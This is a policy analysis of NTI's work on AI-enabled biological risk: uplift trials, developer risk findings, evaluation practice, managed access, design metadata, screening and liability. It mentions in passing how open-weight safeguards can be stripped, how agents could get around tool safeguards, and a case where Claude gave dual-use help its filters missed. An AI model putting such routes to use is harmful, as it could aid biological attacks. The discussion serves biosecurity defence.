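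Its best-known product is a July 2025 statement. More than 35 experts initially signed it, and 43 have now. They include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the geneticist George Church, the former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. All the signatories signed as individuals. One works at Anthropic, but none gave an affiliation with OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

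NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* warns that AI could make biological attacks easier and more damaging, and could weaken defences such as DNA screening and disease surveillance. The signatories think that, without safeguards, somebody might be able to use AI to design a pathogen worse than those in nature "within the next few years", though they call the timeline uncertain. They also worry about AI agents, which carry out many research steps on their own.

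The statement makes few requests that anyone could check. It calls on governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to develop rules and technical safeguards together. Such general wording probably made it easier for people from rival countries to sign. NTI made more specific requests of its own in *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*. It wanted governments and private funders to pay for research on safeguards, and life science funders to consider biosecurity before supporting an AI model. Governments would then promote the best safeguards through guidelines, regulation and financial incentives. Neither text names a test or limit that AI developers should adopt.

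### Two surveys of the technology

NTI also tries to keep officials up to date with a "horizon scan" every six months. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans*, each scan draws on published research, company reports and the views of about 10 to 20 experts, and one of the Forum's working groups comments on the draft. Nikki Teran, a consultant who signed the 2025 statement, wrote the first two scans.

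Teran (2026) consulted 21 experts for the first scan, *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, published in March 2026. She found that LLMs now outperformed virologists on a written test of the virologists' own specialities, and that new biological tools spread fast. For example, Boltz-1, a free program for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules, appeared six months after Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 and performed comparably, although its developers used a quarter of the computing power to train it. The main constraint was data, which are scarcest for the unusual cases that matter most for misuse. The experts disagreed about whether better software could make up for the shortage.

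The spring edition of the twice-yearly scan described steady, incremental progress. OpenAI's GPT-5 had designed and run 36,000 experiments in an automated Ginkgo Bioworks laboratory, but Teran noted that such laboratories could still automate only specific procedures. After finishing her interviews at the start of April, she had to add a section headed "Step-Changes" to cover that month's new models. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, solved 30% of the bioinformatics problems that a panel of experts had failed to solve.

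Several experts told Teran that the field had produced many evaluations without first deciding how much risk was tolerable. Until a government decides how much help with biology is too much, it can't tell from a model's test score whether to restrict the model. But officials also can't choose a sensible limit until they know how scores relate to real abilities, and until recently there was hardly any evidence on that.

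### Trials with beginners in real laboratories

The best evidence on beginners comes from a trial that the research group Active Site ran in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. Earlier hands-on studies had been short or had involved ten people or fewer. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly gave 77 people access to leading LLMs and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. Everyone had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no scientific instruction.

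Participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

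This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because so few people in either group finished. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% would finish with LLMs and 12% without. At the rates Hong and colleagues observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a small hindrance) to 2.62. People with LLMs also got further through most procedures and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Based on this trial, a very large effect is unlikely for those models and users, but a modest one is quite possible.

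Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which suggests that beginners needed to see the techniques. But the LLMs also gave bad advice. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the conversations and laboratory notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND. They examined the DNA assembly task, in which people first had to choose materials and a method, a step they could do at a computer. Only 29 of the 77 people in the LLM group used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. That 41% success rate is higher than one would expect from beginners if hands-on skill was the main obstacle. The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so the figure does not show how everyone would have done with good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer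 make several of the mistakes, and they think a new trial might find more uplift.

LLMs help much more when the task is done entirely on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, across eight sets of problems. The beginners with LLMs also outperformed experts on three of the four sets where Zhang could compare them. The LLMs often did better alone than the beginners did with their help, so the beginners were not getting all the help available.

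Even a large uplift in the laboratory would increase the danger by a smaller factor. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. This is an informed guess, but it reflects how many other things an attacker would need.

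### What developers report about their newest models

Developers have become more worried than the trial alone would justify. In 2025 OpenAI applied its "High" biological risk safeguards to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, while admitting that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic went further in June 2026. In the system card, or safety document, for Claude Mythos 5, it treated the model as having reached CB-1, the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, the threshold for new ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

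MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk finding for the later Mythos 5.1, notes that the company already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. Anthropic now mainly assesses whether a model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. The 2025 trial doesn't show whether current models can do this, because it tested beginners using models that developers have since replaced several times. Company findings are more recent, but they rest partly on judgement, and the company that sells the model sets the threshold. They also apply to the model without safeguards, so they don't measure what an ordinary user can get from it.

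This evidence supports NTI's general claim that AI lowers barriers, though perhaps less for complete beginners than for people with some training and a place to work.

### Viruses designed by AI

Samuel King and colleagues' work with Evo provides evidence that AI can extend what experts do. Evo is a model that learned from DNA sequences much as an LLM learns from text. The team used it to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. They trained it further on related viruses, guided it and filtered its output. Teran reports that 16 of the 302 designs were viable. The 2025 statement had listed whole viral genomes among the things future models might design. King's team released a first version of its paper only two months later, and *Science* published the work in late summer 2026.

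Some reporters presented this as a dramatic step, as in CAI's *Researchers have successfully used AI to create brand new viruses* (2026). Eukaryote, a blogger with academic experience of bacteriophages, disagrees in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026). Eukaryote compares the experiment to training an LLM on poems, including many copies of one famous poem, and then giving it that poem's opening lines. The output may be new, but in eukaryote's view it mainly shows that the model has learned that poem.

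The criticism of the viruses' novelty seems fair. A working variation on a small, well-studied genome is far from a new human pathogen, for which the data are worse and the biology is more complicated. But a variation can matter for safety, since an attacker might want only a modest change to something known. The 2025 *Science* study on redesigned proteins also showed that altered sequences can get past screening software. Eukaryote wants researchers to stop this line of work anyway, before it succeeds. Pappas reported in *Scientific American* that the research was outpacing regulation (*Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?*).

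### Materials, skill and intent

A person with good advice still needs money, equipment, materials and somewhere to work. Hong and colleagues supplied all of these and split the process into separate tasks, so even a high success rate would not have shown that participants could set up a laboratory and carry out a whole project. These practical obstacles are the sceptics' strongest argument, and NTI has never denied them; Carter and colleagues described them in 2023.

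Skill is a less dependable barrier. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and four SecureBio colleagues, 2026) argues that people who rely on this barrier overestimate how much expertise misuse would require. The trial partly supports that argument, because more than half of the internet group grew cells, which the organisers had expected to be hard without a teacher. But very few people in either group finished the core tasks, which supports the view that skill is still a barrier.

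Intent is harder to study, but in September 2026 Anthropic published cases in which people had tried to use its models for worrying biological work. In NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel wrote that there was no longer any question whether people would try. He was reassured that Anthropic had disrupted the activity in each case, and called the risks manageable. But a company can only report the misuse it notices. Two weeks later, his NTI colleague Nathan Paxton pointed to a case in which Claude had given a user information because the research was dual-use and the safeguards had not blocked it. Stiefel also quoted Anthropic's warning that harmful and beneficial uses are often difficult to tell apart.

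Paxton's larger point in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* was that suspicion between governments could start a biological arms race even if AI added little to either side's ability to make a weapon. Biological weapons are slow and unpredictable, so states often have little military reason to want them. But leaders act on what they believe about their rivals, and tend to assume the worst. If American politicians promise to lock China out of AI while prominent people describe the technology as a possible threat to humanity, Chinese leaders may suspect that the United States would use it for weapons. They might then take defensive steps that look threatening to American leaders.

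The argument is plausible, and it gives NTI's unofficial dialogue with Chinese experts a clearer purpose. But it relies on theory and historical analogy, and Paxton offers no evidence that China has changed its view of American biological intentions. It also poses a problem for NTI, because public warnings about AI and bioweapons, including NTI's own, could add to the suspicion.

### Comparing the tests

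In 2026 NTI and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, launched a working group to make biological evaluations easier to compare. SecureBio gives the group technical advice, and NTI says the participants come from organisations in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* separates three kinds of study that people often confuse.

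A capability test measures how well a model performs set tasks. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). A low score would have been harder to interpret, since the testers might have failed to get the best out of the model. A safeguard test measures whether protections stop a model from giving harmful help. If the model refuses every dangerous request, the protections worked in that test, but the model may still contain the knowledge. An uplift study compares people who have AI with people who don't. Active Site's trial, which included o3, found no significant difference in how many people finished. This does not contradict the virology score, because a model can answer a question correctly without enabling a beginner to carry out the answer. Active Site also had the models' safety filters switched off, so the trial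 did not test safeguards.

None of these studies measures risk directly. To estimate risk from their results, an analyst has to specify who the attacker is, what they already have and which step is stopping them, and then show that AI would help with that step. A model that explains virology well adds little danger if the attacker's main obstacle is getting materials. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) also examines how far current tests are from estimating real danger.

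Even two capability tests of the same model can give different results. Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much work they do before answering. Suppose two laboratories put the same 100 biology questions to one model. The first sets the effort to "high" and records 62 correct answers, while the second sets it to "max" and records 71. If neither reports the setting, readers may think that the developer has improved the model or that one laboratory made a mistake. If a government restricted any model scoring above 65, whether it restricted this one would depend on which report it read.

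The working group plans a standard reporting template that should prevent this kind of confusion. It also plans an exercise in which participants apply the same finding to a decision about releasing a model, to see whether they disagree about the evidence, the likely attacker or the amount of risk they would accept. That would help with the complaint in the spring scan, but the group will not set limits itself.

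The group will not test or certify models, audit companies or decide whether a model should be released, and its guidance will be voluntary. Participation is by invitation, and NTI does not publish the list of members, so outsiders cannot check whose interests they represent. Members may discuss only information that is already lawfully public. This makes it easier for Chinese and American evaluators to talk, especially because experts told Teran that export controls might be extended to evaluations. But developers do not always publish settings such as reasoning effort, and the group has agreed not to ask for them.

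## What safeguards does NTI propose for biological AI tools, and would they work?

If an evaluation shows that a biological AI tool is risky, its developer can build safeguards into the model or use managed access, which means giving only validated users access to it. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, November 2024) describes both approaches. It draws on interviews with more than 20 people and concentrates on protein design tools, the most developed kind.

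A developer can leave hazardous data out of a model's training, train the model to avoid hazardous designs, screen its inputs and outputs, or attach a record of how the user made each design. Many of the experts doubted that leaving data out would work, because developers want these models to handle cases absent from their training data. The team behind OpenFold, an open version of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2, had removed whole groups of protein shapes from its training data and found only a limited effect on how well the model predicted them. Training a model to avoid hazards requires a description of what to avoid, but nobody has agreed on one, and publishing it could help an attacker. Screening is difficult too, since scientists cannot yet reliably predict what a protein does from its sequence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful about built-in methods in *A Call for Built-In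 Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI Tools* (2025), but they call for more research and see these methods as a complement to governance.

All of these safeguards are weaker if the developer releases the model openly. A fully open release includes the code, the training data and the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the code, the weights and enough computing power can run the model privately. They may be able to remove a screening step by deleting a few lines of code, or retrain the model on data the developer left out. The developer cannot undo the release, because other people keep their copies. Carter and colleagues therefore expected that built-in safeguards would need managed access to protect them. They also mentioned early research on building models whose useful functions would stop working if the safeguards were removed.

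### How many models have safeguards?

An often-cited figure is that fewer than 3% of biological AI models have any safeguards. It comes from *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), in which Villalobos and Atanasov described a dataset of more than 360 models compiled for the research group Epoch AI. They counted data filtering, risk evaluations, refusals and access controls as safeguards, and noted that the most capable models tended to have more of them.

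Epoch AI's newer count, in *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Of these, 3.2% have documented safeguards, or 1.4% (about 17 models) without the leading LLMs. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the newer one reports risk evaluations separately. Epoch AI used language models to extract most of the information from scientific papers. Its staff checked by hand every safeguard the software found, but not most of the other entries, so they may have missed some safeguards. Developers may also have safeguards that their papers don't mention. Epoch AI did not assess whether the safeguards worked.

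Many biological tools would be of little use to an attacker, so the low share is less alarming than it sounds, and the riskiest tools matter more. In 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe assessed leading tools for their Global Risk Index. They judged 23% of them to have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open.

### The managed access framework

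*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out NTI's plan for deciding who should get which tools. Carter and Butchello drew on six case studies, interviews with 15 more people and a workshop, but the recommendations are their own. The framework has four risk levels and two forms of access. Users can either receive the whole model or use it through an application programming interface (API), sending requests to a copy on someone else's computers and getting back only the results. The framework allows easier access through an API because the host keeps control of the model and its safeguards.

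| Risk level | Whole model | Use through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user would give an email address or phone number that software can check, and show a link to an institution or group with a relevant interest. If users must have a reason for access, the developer would confirm their identity by a call or an official document, and look for evidence that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications or a company's stated mission. These users would also complete training on preventing misuse, if such training existed. If users must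 have a specific project, the developer would also check their plans, perhaps by reading a grant document or contacting a colleague. DNA companies go further with their riskiest orders, and often ask for a biosafety officer's signature.

A developer would choose the level by comparing the tool with a list of ways people could misuse that type of tool. New experimental data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything known, and usefulness across many organisms would all count towards a higher level. Carter and Butchello's example for level 1 is a model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules. Their example for level 4 is a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new laboratory results.

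The level 3 example is a model trained on the genomes of adeno-associated virus, which gene therapists use to carry genes into patients' cells. It designs versions of the virus that a patient's existing immunity is less likely to block. Before a university researcher could download the whole model, the developer would check their affiliation, confirm their identity on a video call and look up their publications. The licence would forbid passing the model on. If the researcher used an API instead, the email and affiliation checks would be enough, and the host could watch for unusual requests, such as an attempt to apply the model to a different virus.

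A general foundation model, trained on sequences from across the living world but never validated in the laboratory, is at level 2. Anyone could use it through an API, and anyone whose affiliation had been checked could download it. The narrow model is more restricted because it deals directly with how a virus escapes immunity, even though it probably would not work on other viruses.

A weakness of this ranking is that the foundation model gets a low level partly because it lacks laboratory validation, which other people can supply later. The framework also counts usefulness across many organisms as a risk factor. Samuel King's team, for example, trained Evo further on bacteriophages and then showed that some of its designs worked. A developer could raise a model's level after such a result, but could not recover the copies already downloaded. The framework would be safer if developers set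 a model's level by what it could do after further training, though that is harder to predict.

### Records, screening and monitoring

Managed access is meant to keep other safeguards in place. NTI worked with the software company Lattice Automation to develop one of these, a signed record of how somebody designed a sequence. The record would help a DNA company judge an order unlike anything in its databases, and might avoid the delay of questioning the customer.

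Lattice Automation and NTI's *A Proposal for Biodesign Metadata Exchange for Use in Biosecurity* (2025) explains how the system would work. The design tool logs each change to a sequence, along with the user, time and software. It also calculates a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the design file. When the user exports the design, the tool encrypts or signs the record so that the user cannot edit it unnoticed. The DNA company recalculates the checksum to confirm that the record matches the ordered sequence. It can then trace the changes back to see, for instance, whether the design started from a known toxin.

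The record travels separately from the design, so a company can keep its existing file formats and ask for the record only when it has doubts. But every tool must calculate the checksum the same way, since even switching from capital to small letters would change it. The system also depends on the design software being trustworthy. Even an honest history can be confusing, as in one of the paper's examples, a harmless project that a postdoctoral researcher altered over 18 months before a student inherited it, renamed its parts and made many variants.

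NTI's *Improving Biosecurity through Metadata Capture* says the records will reduce both missed hazards and false alarms. The technical paper makes more cautious claims. In August 2025, the developers had working open-source code but still planned to evaluate it with industry partners and have people try to defeat it. More than a year later, NTI still called the system a prototype. Scientists might also adopt it because a reliable history makes a design easier to reproduce and could speed up an order.

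NTI has also developed a method for screening what users put into protein design tools. A request to redesign a known toxin may be easier to recognise than the unfamiliar sequence that results, but requests that do not start from a known hazard are harder to recognise. According to NTI, experts it brought together in September 2024 concluded that screening by protein structure or predicted function needed more work. In February 2026, Yassif called NTI's screening method new but gave no figures for how many hazards it catches or how many harmless requests it stops. Carter and colleagues had suggested trying screening at a company that designs proteins for paying clients, which would be a demanding test because such a company has a strong incentive to accept every job.

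Monitoring is the least developed of the three proposals. The host of an API could count a user's requests, look for unusual patterns and recheck heavy users. Software could flag requests involving high-risk pathogens, and some of the people Carter and Butchello consulted suggested a link to law enforcement. Carter and Butchello admit that many of these methods need investment before they can find real risks without obstructing useful work. AI agents make monitoring more urgent. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, warns that agents can run specialised tools for people and could also replicate or get around the tools' safeguards.

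Google DeepMind's watermark for AI-designed proteins, which Kohli, Stutz and colleagues (2026) announced in September in *SynthID Bio*, has had more laboratory testing. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them*, reported that watermarked proteins bound to three targets as well as unmarked ones did. This is good evidence that the watermark need not impair a protein, but binding tests don't measure how well the watermark would survive an attempt to remove it.

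### Objections to managed access

Carter and Butchello acknowledge that there is no established way to assign risk levels. A proper assessment needs people who understand both weapons programmes and biology, and few developers have access to them. Developers who want their tools to be widely used also have a reason to choose a low level. NTI replies that developers already make these decisions with almost no guidance, so even a rough framework is an improvement. Yassif said NTI would next define the risk tiers more clearly. This is reasonable for a first version, but funders or governments can rely on the levels only if different developers would assign the same level to the same tool. NTI could test this cheaply by asking several developers to rate tools from the same descriptions.

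A more serious objection is that capable tools are already openly available. Restricting a new one may achieve little if a free equivalent exists or soon will, as happened when Boltz-1 matched AlphaFold 3 within six months. Managed access therefore makes most sense for tools that others cannot easily copy, especially those that depend on unpublished laboratory data. It would not protect against misuse of tools people have already downloaded, so DNA screening and other later checks would have to.

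Scientists also need to inspect and repeat each other's results. When *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in 2024 without the code, researchers objected so strongly that Google DeepMind promised to release more of the model. Carter and Butchello would treat peer review and replication as good reasons for full access, even at the higher levels. This should satisfy reviewers the developer can identify, but it would do less for people who want to build on the work without asking permission. Restricting access would also still conflict with the rules of journals and funders that require open release. One US national laboratory in the case studies had kept an epidemic model closed and found very few journals willing to publish its results.

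Checks on legitimacy tend to favour well-known institutions and could exclude good researchers in poorer countries or new organisations. Carter and Butchello recommend flexible criteria, such as accepting a reasonable explanation from a user without the usual credentials. One interviewee wanted a person to make the decision instead of software, but a person can be biased too, and careful judgement costs more than an automatic check. Carter and Butchello also argue that APIs can widen access, because an open model is of little use to somebody without the computers or programming skills to run it. This is true of many users. Some scientists, however, may be reluctant to identify themselves because they fear their research interests could lead to funding cuts or intimidation.

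The practical burden on developers may be the hardest problem. Universities produce most of the published models, often with short grants and staff who soon leave. Releasing a model openly costs little and keeps it available after the money runs out, whereas an API needs years of computing, maintenance and user checks. NTI wants funders to pay for computing and for shared platforms that would do this work for many developers. Commercial platforms show that shared hosting is possible, but interviewees warned that a new platform would be expensive and that foreign scientists might not trust one run by the US government. Without such funding, managed access will probably remain limited to large companies and well-funded laboratories.

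### Controlling data or checking identities

Another approach is to control the data that people could use to build dangerous models. A 2026 proposal for Biosecurity Data Levels would sort biological datasets by risk and protect the most hazardous ones most strictly. Yassif supports tiered controls like these and argues that they should cover new data, because withdrawing data that is already public would probably fail and could harm disease surveillance. Most of the data for future models does not exist yet, so there is still time to set up controls. It is unclear whether they should cover only data on human pathogens or a wider range.

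Controlling data, unlike controlling models, can stop somebody from training an equivalent model elsewhere. GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, already requires users to register and accept its terms. The OpenFold result shows that models can sometimes perform well without the missing data, but OpenFold predicts protein shapes, which follow common physical rules. A model has fewer such rules to rely on when predicting how a change affects a particular pathogen, so withholding detailed laboratory measurements of such changes is more likely to work than withholding sequences in general.

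The other alternative borrows from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to verify customers' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. The host of a biological tool could do the same, and Lattice Automation and NTI think their design records could help. NTI's framework already includes a lighter version of these checks. The main difference is that banks are legally required to carry them out, while developers can ignore NTI. A shared identity service could also spare small laboratories from checking every user themselves. But identity checks do nothing about models that people can download anonymously, and a verified scientist can still misuse a tool. Identity checks are better for managing hosted tools, and data controls are better for preventing uncontrolled copies of the most dangerous models, so neither replaces the other.

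### Who uses managed access?

Several organisations already manage access in ways that resemble NTI's framework. Anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3 through Google DeepMind's server, but only academic and other non-commercial users can download the weights. EvolutionaryScale, an AI company, offers its full ESM3 protein model through an API and gives academics open access to a smaller version. Microsoft and IBBIS use tiered access for the sensitive material from their study of redesigned proteins, and CEPI has committed to an equitable access platform for its tools. All of these arrangements predate the framework, and NTI drew on them, so they are not evidence of its influence. They do show that managed access is practical for organisations with money and staff.

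In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) said it was making models and agents available to trusted partners working to prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. The company treats these as restricted releases under its own safety framework, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). This is similar to what NTI recommends, but the company did not credit NTI. NTI planned to build a platform with partners to demonstrate managed access. A platform that ordinary university developers chose to use would be stronger evidence than another large company's scheme. Funders could encourage this by requiring access plans as a condition of grants, perhaps through the reviews they promised under the Bio Funders Compact.

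### Insurance and liability

Developers might also take more care if they expected to pay for the harm their tools caused. NTI proposed insurance incentives in 2018 and returned to the subject in October 2026. In NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology*, Daniel Irowa-Omoregie and Jake Jordan point out that liability gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, and that insurers can make safer practices a condition of cover. Courts are already considering what AI companies owe people harmed through their products, in cases claiming that chatbots contributed to deaths.

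The question is harder in biology because one company may supply the model, another the DNA and a third the laboratory, and none of them sees the whole project. An infection can also spread to other countries long after the original mistake, which makes it hard to decide which country's courts should hear a case or whose insurance should pay. Irowa-Omoregie and Jordan want insurers, lawyers and biosecurity experts to work on these problems before an incident occurs.

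Insurance would probably work better for small accidents than for the catastrophes that most concern NTI. Insurers set prices from past losses, and they have no record of AI-assisted outbreaks. A pandemic could also cost far more than any developer or insurer could pay, so liability would cover only a small part of the harm. Insurers could still influence companies through policies that cover smaller risks. For example, an insurer could refuse to cover a laboratory for ordinary contamination unless the laboratory bought DNA from suppliers that screen their orders, or it could require a company that hosts a design tool to check its users.
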